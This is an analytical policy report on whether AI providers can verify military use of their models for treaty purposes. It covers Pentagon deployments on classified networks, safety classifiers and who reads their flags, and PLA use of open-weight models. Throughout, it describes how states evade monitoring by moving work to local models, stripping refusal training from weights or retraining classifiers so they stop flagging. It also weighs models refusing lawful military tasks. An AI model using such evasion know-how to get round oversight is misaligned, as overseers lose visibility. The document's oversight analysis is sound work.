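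Anthropic compares its own arrangement to resident bank examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The point about authority is a good one, because bank examiners have legal powers and a bank can't dismiss them. A treaty inspector would need similar powers, which only the host government could grant and which it might later withdraw. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to publish ideas by mid-December 2026 for how governments could back outside evaluators, including their funding, independence and access.

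The assignments described here are evidence that a company can let outsiders work with its confidential records and publish some of what they find, but none involves searching customers' accounts for state use. Access to a government's conversations, the hardest part of the treaty problem, remains untried.

Resident inspection has worked between rivals before. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspections lasted thirteen years. Each government had a reason to tolerate the inspectors at its own factory because it had inspectors at the other's. The United States and China could make a similar exchange, since both have large AI providers.

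The inspectors at Votkinsk had to recognise a missile, but inspectors of a provider's records would have to understand military planning in another language and know how somebody might alter a log. People with these skills are expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A provider's government would also worry that a rival's inspectors were learning how to evade detection. Under nuclear safeguards, a state can refuse particular inspectors, and OpenAI has a similar right to approve Transluce's staff. A state that refused inspectors freely could keep out the people most likely to find something wrong.

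### The Geneva decision

The best-known intergovernmental talks on military AI concern autonomous weapons and are far from settling such questions. On November 21, 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, ended a five-day conference in Geneva. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had earlier backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. A reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed during the final night.

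AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presents the outcome as a step towards an agreement, but notes that countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, are reluctant to be bound. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) emphasises the delay, since 128 countries are due to keep talking until 2028. The convention works by consensus, so either Russia or the United States could still block binding rules then.

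The delegates don't appear to be discussing verification, and they haven't yet agreed that there will be any prohibitions to verify. None of the draft wording that Løvold reports deals with verification, and the convention has no inspectorate of its own.

The planning staff's pledge might be easier to check than a ban on autonomous weapons. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today, and as limited even after five years of serious effort. They think the same effort could make rules on data centre computing verifiable, and a hosted model runs in a data centre. But the Geneva talks are mainly about weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision, so they probably wouldn't cover an officer who asks a model for a list of targets and then approves it.

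### How states would respond

A state that knows its prompts may become evidence has a reason to stop using hosted models for anything incriminating, even if discovery is unlikely. Suppose the harm from exposure would be twenty times the benefit of using the better hosted model for a year. The state should then stop using it for violations once the chance of exposure passes 5% a year. Monitoring could therefore drive away violators well before it became good enough to catch many of them.

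Some users already behave this way. The Chinese teams described in OpenAI's Takaichi case relied on local models, and the developers of the virology platform rerouted sensitive questions away from Claude. They may have been avoiding refusals and bans more than exposure, so their behaviour is only weak evidence of what states would do under a treaty. But a government facing a public accusation of breaking a treaty would have a stronger reason to switch models than a researcher frustrated by blocked requests.

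The departures would also make the remaining records misleading. In the earlier illustration, the chance of detecting a prohibited request fell from about 41% to about 5% when the staff moved sensitive work off hosted models. Suppose a verifier thinks it equally likely that the staff made one such request or none, and then finds nothing in the records. The verifier should lower the probability of a breach from 50% to about 37% if the chance of detection was 41%, but only to about 49% if it was 5%. A verifier who didn't know that the staff had moved the work would use the 41% figure and be more reassured than the records justify.

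A home government can slow this process by using the records quietly, as it does with other intelligence. Formal reporting under a treaty would make the monitoring public, although the companies' own threat reports have largely done that already. Providers also have a commercial interest in discretion, because foreign ministries that fear exposure may move their ordinary work elsewhere as well as their sensitive work.

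A treaty could try to prevent such departures by requiring the planning staff to do all its language-model work on declared accounts. The provider's billing records would then show if the 200 officers went from sending 4,000 requests a day to 400. But the state could blame the drop on a budget cut or a cheaper supplier. It could also keep the total at 4,000 by having the officers translate routine documents on the monitored service while using another to choose targets.

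## What can a provider still see on a classified or air-gapped network?

Armed forces do their most sensitive planning on closed networks, which have no connection to the internet. If one of the 200 planning officers asks a model there to rank a rival's air bases, the request never reaches the servers where the model's developer normally keeps its logs. What the developer can still learn depends on who runs the model and its safety software inside the network. A 2026 dispute between the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) and its AI suppliers made an unusual amount of detail about this public.

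### How a model gets inside

A trained model is mostly a large file of numbers, its weights. To put a model on a closed network, the developer gives a copy to a cloud company or defence contractor with the right clearances, which carries it in, for instance on portable drives, and installs it on computers inside. A contractor may then connect the model to software that officers already use. Claude reached US classified networks through the Maven Smart System, a military platform made by the contractor Palantir, as Tillipman notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026).

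The customer tests each model before using it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), cloud providers and the Pentagon ran security tests and their own evaluations of Claude. The evaluations included giving the model prompts that imitated real work and comparing its answers with people's. Anthropic did not run or supervise these evaluations, and only responded to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

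Anthropic can't patch an installed model like ordinary software, so an update means training a new model, which the customer tests and approves before replacing the old one. On its own servers, Anthropic could tighten a filter within a day of seeing a reason to, but on a closed network it can't see how the model is used or make changes that quickly.

Users' logins, prompts, uploaded files and tool calls stay with the customer. The developer knows which model it supplied, on what terms and at what price. If it charges by usage, someone also has to tell it the total, but under a flat fee it would not get that figure.

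The developer can learn a little more from complaints. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to find out what the agency was trying to do before it could fix the problem. If a model refused to rank air bases for a planning staff, the staff would likewise have to explain the task or do without the model's help, though they could keep the explanation vague.

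A classified cloud may be just as cut off from the internet, but the developer can sometimes keep its own safety software and cleared employees inside it. Their presence affects what the developer can see much more than whether a cloud company or the armed forces own the computers.

| | Contractor installs the model; customer controls everything | Classified cloud where the developer runs the safety stack |
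|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Customer only | Developer's classifiers process them; its cleared staff may read some |
| Safety flags | Customer, if anything records them | Developer's cleared staff, if the contract gives them access |
| Changes to the filters | Customer has to install them | Developer can make them, within the contract |
| What the developer's uncleared staff learn | Contract, model version, support requests | The same, plus whatever the customer's security officers release |

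### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, in March 2025. Claude Gov is separate from the Claude for Government product described earlier. The usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition. A monitor in Claude Gov scored prompts for risk and recorded the scores, but Anthropic couldn't read them and the monitor couldn't block anything.

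In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. The written justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain back doors.

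Anthropic sued, and defended itself largely by saying that it could neither see nor touch the model. Its staff said so in sworn declarations in March, and its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) repeated the claim to the federal appeals court in Washington in April. The brief partly responded to questions from the judges, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026).

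According to the brief, Anthropic has no remote kill switch, its employees can't log in to a Pentagon system, and it "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". A cleared Anthropic engineer whom the Pentagon invites in to help might see some of how officers use the model, but only with the Pentagon's permission and under its supervision.

Anthropic was accused of planning sabotage, so it had an obvious interest in claiming that it could not see into the Pentagon's systems. But the Pentagon had full access to those systems and every reason to prove the company wrong. In April Michael was still listing ways the company could affect Claude after delivery. By August the government had backed away from the theory of a back door, and the district court treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier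 in itself than any other "black box" model. Public evidence on a classified system is unlikely to get much better than this, although it covers only one company's arrangement.

The government then argued that Anthropic could hide a new restriction in a future model before delivering it. Even if that were true, it would only let Anthropic influence what the Pentagon did with Claude, and Anthropic would still have no way to find out what that was.

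The Washington Post reported that Claude was generating proposed targets for the US campaign in the war with Iran, according to Tillipman. This is very close to what the planning staff has pledged not to do, and the public learned of it from journalists. Bloomberg later asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. Amodei didn't know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

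A company that can't see the logs can still ask its contractors how its models are being used. One Anthropic executive raised with a Pentagon software vendor the use of Claude in a military operation, and Michael's memo cited this as a sign of hostility. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. At a hearing in July, a government lawyer argued that no company executive should question how and why the military used the company's technology, according to the live notes in Parloff (2026), *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Other suppliers will probably be more careful about asking.

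### OpenAI's safety stack

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on the day Hegseth announced the designation. The company named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. It claimed it could "independently verify" that nobody crossed them, because the model would run only in the cloud, behind classifiers that OpenAI would run and update. Cleared OpenAI engineers would help the military, and cleared safety researchers would also be involved. A few days later, the company added that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use the service without a new agreement.

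Much of this is technically plausible. If every request passes through OpenAI's software, the company can score it much as it would on its ordinary service. Because the model stays in the cloud, the Pentagon also has no copy on a laptop or drone, where OpenAI's classifiers would miss its use. But OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would be impossible under the agreement because they need a model on the device itself. That seems too strong, since a model in a data centre could choose a target and send it to a weapon by radio, at least while the link held.

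Some of the contract is now public because The Intercept sued and obtained more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's deals with four AI companies. An amendment dated February 27 provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations. The government blacked out all of the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The heading fits OpenAI's account, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI oversees the Pentagon's use of the system, the Pentagon oversees OpenAI, or both.

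Another document in the release described models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom refuse a military request. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that this document was a draft. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* gives reasons to doubt this. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, nothing it received was labeled a draft, and a government lawyer at first confirmed that the document was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and eventually promised to supply the correct document.

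OpenAI says it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. The later amendment has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out its text. The papers show that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, but they don't establish that OpenAI agreed to supply one.

Even if the model rarely refused requests, OpenAI might still be able to see how it was being used. A company can allow a request and still record it, and an officer who gets an answer has less reason to disguise the next question. Verification depends more on whether the classifiers keep flagging requests that the model no longer refuses, and on who reads the flags.

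### Who reads the flags?

One person could easily review the flagged requests from a single planning staff. Its 200 officers send 4,000 requests a day, so a classifier that wrongly flags one innocent request in a thousand, as in the earlier example, would produce four false alarms a day. At five minutes each, these would take 20 minutes to read. But if 100,000 people across the armed forces used the service at the same rate, there would be 2,000 false alarms a day, which would take about 167 hours to read. OpenAI would need 21 full-time reviewers with security clearances, which take time to get. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before giving the company a Top Secret facility clearance.

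The Pentagon could supply the reviewers instead, since it has cleared staff. But then OpenAI would rely on its customer to report the customer's own breaches, and "independently verify" would no longer be accurate. The published extracts don't settle who does this work.

The reviewers would also need a rule they could apply to text. Under the contract, the Pentagon may not use the model to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. A reviewer who finds the model directing a weapon therefore has to work out whether the Pentagon's own policy required human control. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it was signed. Tillipman replies that the public can't assess how that works without the contract's full text, and that the government will often be the only one interpreting the rules when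 it matters.

The ban on domestic surveillance has a similar weakness because it covers only intentional surveillance. If an officer asks for a summary of foreign messages and the answer includes the names of forty Americans, the reviewer can see the names but not whether the officer was looking for them. Tillipman suggests either defining surveillance to include foreseeable by-products like these names, or giving them special handling whatever the officer intended.

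### Whom could the reviewers tell?

If a cleared OpenAI reviewer finds a clear breach, the reviewer could take the prompt to an inspector general or Congress but not to a foreign inspector, because the prompt is secret. The reviewer may not even be allowed to describe it to colleagues without clearance, who could include some of the people deciding whether to end the contract.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke it. Outsiders would probably notice the termination, but they wouldn't know why it happened, and companies end contracts for many reasons. Tillipman points out that the prohibited use would already have taken place by then.

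The government might not let a supplier leave, either. Before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to make Anthropic provide Claude without its restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defence. The Washington Post reported that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was available.

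A foreign government could therefore infer very little from OpenAI's silence. If the reviewers recognised half of all breaches and outsiders eventually heard about one in ten of those, a government that initially put the chance of a breach at 50% should still put it at about 49% after hearing nothing. Even if better classifiers helped the reviewers catch every breach, the figure would fall only to about 47%.

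### When a filter blocks a lawful order

Under the agreement, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's model for all lawful purposes, while OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack. Tillipman asks which term prevails if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. In a January memo, Hegseth told the department to use models free from policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications, which suggests the Pentagon would put lawful use first. Tillipman reads those constraints as including technical filters as well as contract terms.

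Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, doesn't seem eager for a fight over it. He told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped the government would work with OpenAI because its models were the best, "even if our safety stack annoys them". In a private memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the safety layer in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival within hours of losing the Pentagon's business, so the memo is weak evidence about how the system works.

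Disputes over blocked requests could also gradually reduce what OpenAI sees. If the Pentagon objects that a classifier keeps blocking legitimate target analysis, the easiest fix is to retrain it to treat target analysis as normal. The requests would then go through without a flag, and nobody at OpenAI would have a reason to read them. The company could avoid this by having the classifier record these requests without blocking them.

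### Google and xAI

Google agreed in April to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. It also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, which credits The Information with the first report. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that Google "can't veto usage".

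Under the agreement, Gemini "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that experts say this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove a technical safeguard if it prevented a lawful use. If the Pentagon asked Google to remove one, Google would learn roughly what kind of work the safeguard had blocked, although the Pentagon could avoid revealing much by asking Google to relax every safeguard at once.

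Nearly 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal when it leaked, and about a thousand eventually signed. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues feared the military would deploy their work in dangerous ways that they "cannot see or verify". If the Pentagon runs Gemini on the air-gapped version of Google's cloud, which customers control themselves, the employees are right that they can't see how it is used, because Google will have no logs to check. The OpenAI agreement suggests that classified work can be less opaque than this. But neither Axios nor Nolan describes any monitoring by Google, and a promise to change the filters on request doesn't let Google see how the model is used.

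Much less is public about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has also accepted "all lawful use". None of the Google or xAI papers that The Intercept obtained has a section on system oversight like the one in OpenAI's amendment. However, the papers do not include the two companies' agreements for classified networks, which the government had not yet released and which could contain such a section.

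Altman expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on suppliers to monitor a state, because the state can give its sensitive work to the supplier that monitors it least.

### The Pentagon's objections

The Pentagon has good reasons for not wanting a supplier to control its models. The most practical is that a filter might block permitted work at a critical moment. In a mild example at the CDC, people doing permitted work ran into a safeguard meant for somebody else. If this happened while officers were directing air defences, people could die before anyone reached the company. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic denies ever seeking a role in operational decisions and says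 it offered contract language ruling one out.

Government lawyers also argued that nobody can inspect a model the way an armourer can take apart a rifle. Each new version might contain a restriction that the supplier hasn't mentioned, and tests could miss it because they cover only a tiny share of possible prompts. This worry is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier, not only Anthropic.

The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the Washington case, argues that military decisions belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* says a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. People who dislike this administration might still hesitate to give a company's executives a veto over how an elected government fights.

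Secrecy is another reason to deny the supplier access, even if it can only monitor use. If a company collected flagged prompts from every command, they would reveal what the armed forces were worried about, and foreign intelligence services would try very hard to steal them.

Most of these objections are much stronger against a supplier that can interfere than against one that can only read a record afterwards. A monitor that only records scores can't stop an air defence system. The Pentagon used Claude Gov for about a year with such a monitor in place, although it may have accepted it partly because Anthropic couldn't read the scores. A record that the state keeps for others to check later is therefore more realistic than live supervision by the company, provided that they can trust the record.

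### Where the Anthropic cases stand

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to bring two cases. So far it has won one and lost the other. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, struck down one designation, and blocked President Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon can still choose another supplier.

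On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, so the ban on military contracts stands. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That danger doesn't depend on a back door, because a model could refuse as a result of its training. The majority can therefore be right about the risk even if Anthropic can see nothing after delivery.

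On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been removing Claude from its systems, and a government lawyer told Lin in July that it expected to finish by September 30.

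If the September ruling survives, it will make suppliers more cautious. Anthropic had asked for two limits on use and could not monitor either. A company that insisted on reading the Pentagon's prompts would be asking for much more, and would know that the government could exclude it from military work for being difficult to work with.

### Checking a contract and checking a treaty

Even if OpenAI's arrangement works as the company describes, with its own cleared staff reading every flag, they could read an exchange that breaks a treaty and correctly conclude that there was nothing to report. Suppose the United States has promised a rival by treaty not to select targets with language models. An officer on an American planning staff asks the model to rank twelve air bases, reads the answer and approves the list. This breaks the treaty but crosses none of OpenAI's red lines, because a human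 made the decision and the work was lawful under American rules.

The treaty's parties could ask for the pledge to be added to the contract, so that the classifiers also looked for target selection. The reviewers might then find the breach, but they would still be employees of an American company, bound by American secrecy law and paid under a contract with the party they were checking. OpenAI mainly needs to satisfy itself, and if it suspects something, it can ask the Pentagon for an explanation. A foreign verifier has to convince governments that trust neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI, so it needs evidence it can take out of the building and show them.

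OpenAI's staff would also see only how the officers used OpenAI's model, even though a target list from Gemini or Grok would breach the treaty just as much.

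## What changes when a state runs an open-weight model itself?

If the 200 planning officers run an open-weight model on their own servers, no provider handles their requests. A technician downloads the weights once, perhaps at home, and copies them onto as many machines as needed. The website that stores the files may log the download, but the model's developer never receives a prompt. In the earlier calculation, the chance of detecting a prohibited request depended first on the share of such requests sent to hosted models. Here that share is zero, so better classifiers and longer retention don't improve detection.

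Account vetting also disappears. A developer can ask people for their names before they download a model, but anyone who has the files can pass them on. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, which jointly investigated Chinese models, point out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. If an inspector asked the planning staff whether they used DeepSeek, officers who knew the software only by its military name might honestly say no.

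The developer can't withdraw access either. In June 2026 Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every user because the model ran on servers that it or its partners controlled. If DeepSeek took its weights off the internet, every existing copy would keep working.

A provider's classifiers run outside the model, so they don't come with the download. The model's training to refuse certain requests does, but it is stored in the weights, and anyone who has them can undo it. The House committees put the cost of stripping the safeguards from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing, which a defence ministry could easily afford. A staff with its own copy of a model could remove the refusals without having to explain its work to the developer, as the CDC did.

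### From Llama to DeepSeek

An early case became public through an academic paper. In June 2024, Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, described ChatBIT, a model they had built on Meta's open-weight Llama 2 to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Reuters reported on the paper that November. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called any use by the PLA unauthorised, but it had no practical way to stop it. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* concluded in 2025 that the PLA had very likely adapted models from Meta and several Chinese developers for intelligence work. It also relied on public evidence, including patents, research papers and procurement records.

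In 2025, Chinese military buyers were asking for Chinese models by name. Reuters saw a dozen People's Liberation Army (PLA) tenders from that year that referred to DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes a continuing debate within the PLA, with some powerful institutions backing DeepSeek and others doubting its usefulness.

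More detail has come out this year. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, draws on thousands of procurement documents the PLA published over three years. The House committees also examined military purchasing records, and IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) details several of them.

| Date | Models | What the military asked for | Reported by |
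|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A model on a military office network, adapted for local use | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range (a training site for computer attack and defence) in Anhui | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document drafting, flight path analysis and image comparison | McFaul and Bresnick |
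| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Software development and AI agents on an internal network without internet access | IANS |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions, run locally | IANS |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range | IANS |

These notices are good evidence that PLA units want open-weight models on their own networks, but much weaker evidence of what the units do with them. Both cyber range notices asked for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", and they could describe two facilities or one that the military failed to buy the first time. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek, and McFaul and Bresnick say their documents don't support comprehensive claims about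 what the PLA has adopted. The PLA also chooses what to publish, and it would presumably be less likely to publish a notice for a Taiwan war targeting system than one for help with medical records.

A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, carried in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), includes a paper from PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. The unit's researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that would run entirely inside military networks. OpenAI might once have held records of the summarising, but it could not have any records of the finished model's use.

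A developer may still learn something about military users if they ask for its help. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed. Even if the visitors wanted technical support, Zhipu would know only what they chose to tell it.

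### American and allied systems

Western armed forces use open weights for much the same reasons. In November 2024, days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT, Meta announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and it later extended the permission to allied governments. The contractor Scale AI introduced Defense Llama, a version for planning military and intelligence operations, and offered it only inside controlled US government environments. Meta would not see American officers' prompts there, just as it did not see the prompts of the researchers behind ChatBIT.

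Another contractor, EdgeRunner AI, published a paper in October 2025 on a model for air-gapped military devices. The company built the model by fine-tuning OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. On most of the company's tests, which covered subjects such as combat medicine and cyber operations, the small model matched or beat GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading hosted model.

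The public knows about the American systems because companies advertise them, and about the Chinese ones because researchers publish and the PLA invites bids. None of these cases was discovered through a provider's logs. Governments and companies could stop publishing this material at any time, so a verifier shouldn't take a lack of new cases as evidence that use has stopped.

### How far behind are open weights?

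States have less reason to run their own models if the hosted ones are much better. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by how long ago a public proprietary model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The best open model's lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it will keep growing until a better open model appears.

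The lag seems longer for breaking into computer systems. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier's scores from six to seven months before. The House committees argue that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind. Their main example is a Zhipu model that built complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is close to six, so the disagreement is mostly about whether a lag of that length is safe.

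Even a short lag between open-weight and hosted models keeps some state users on hosted services. Users in China and Russia evaded Anthropic's regional rules when they could have downloaded a Chinese model instead. They wouldn't have gone to this trouble if the free models did everything they needed. A state trying to break into a rival's networks will also want a model at least as good as the one defending them.

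Most work on a planning staff is easier than that. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla estimates that closed models' lead matters mainly for software tasks that would take a person eight to twelve hours, and that either kind of model can do shorter ones. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also found that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding and agent work that made Anthropic's revenue grow. They add that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the model that made the company famous in January 2025, for economically valuable work. PLA units were issuing tenders for DeepSeek models that year, so they were evidently willing to use a weaker model.

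The lag is also temporary for any fixed task. Suppose that in January hosted models first become good enough to rank air bases, and that open-weight models catch up in April. Under a ten-year treaty starting that January, the planning staff would need a hosted model to rank bases for the first three months and could do without one for the remaining 117.

Some users, including the consultant in Mali and Unit 96941, have used a hosted model to help build systems that then run locally. If this pattern is common, provider records will tend to show how a state built a system but not how the state later uses it. That is a serious problem for the planning staff's pledge, which forbids the use but may not forbid building the system.

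### Open weights on rented servers

A state without enough suitable chips can rent them from a cloud company and install the weights itself. Most of the requests that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed were for chips on the military's own premises, but several were for rented computing. In July 2024, one PLA unit wanted to rent 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer. It wanted a supplier that could provide certain Nvidia chips, including the A100, which US export controls cover.

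The cloud company knows who pays, which chips the customer uses, for how long, and how much data goes in and out, but it usually doesn't inspect what the customer runs on them. If the planning staff rented sixteen chips for a year, the bill would look the same whether the officers translated documents or chose targets. The model's developer would learn even less. Airbnb, for example, told House investigators that it ran customised Qwen models on US servers for customer support without having paid or made a commercial agreement with any Chinese developer.

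Some companies host open-weight models and sell access through an API. Cloutier and colleagues report that one of these, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. These companies receive the prompts, so they could keep the same records as OpenAI or Anthropic. But if the planning staff's 4,000 daily requests came to 2,000 tokens each, they would make up about one five-millionth of Fireworks' traffic. Many companies can host the same weights, so a state could also choose the one that keeps the fewest records.

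US law does not yet require cloud companies in general to identify their foreign customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring US providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes. AGORA, a database of AI policy, still lists the rule as proposed in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argues that companies would have to collect insecure scans of identity documents, and that it was unclear whether the information would help against malicious activity. A customer's real name would be more useful to a treaty verifier than this suggests, because the verifier could compare it with a state's declaration, but it wouldn't show what the customer did with the chips.

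A narrower rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters also have to investigate who owns or controls their customers. Before the rule, US export controls didn't stop overseas data centres from giving Chinese companies remote access to chips that needed a licence to be shipped to China. BIS had decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

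According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already supply such companies have 90 days to get a licence, and BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 H100s. The PLA laboratory that wanted sixteen would have needed about 2% of that, and the planning staff would probably need no more. Small rentals could still fall under the rule if other Chinese customers pushed the same data centre over the threshold, but the data centre would only have to establish who the customer was, and a front company could defeat that check much as it could defeat Anthropic's.

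Congress may go further with the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS direct authority over remote access to controlled technology. The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it in July as still moving through Congress.

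### Restricting release

Some proposals would limit how weights spread. Under staged release, a developer offers a model only as a hosted service for some months and then decides whether to publish the weights. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing progressively larger versions over nine months. The hosted period would produce provider records and might reveal a dangerous use in time to withhold the weights. But it would help only with new models, and only if every leading developer took part. If only American companies had stopped publishing weights in 2026, the planning staff would have lost Amazon Ergo but could still have downloaded the better model, Kimi.

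Licences that restrict use have already failed to stop the most obvious violators, the researchers who built ChatBIT despite Meta's terms. Such licences can deter a contractor that fears a lawsuit, which is presumably why Meta changed its terms before American defence companies adopted Llama. But a licence gives the developer no way to detect a violation on a closed network. A model with such a licence also wouldn't count as open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour.

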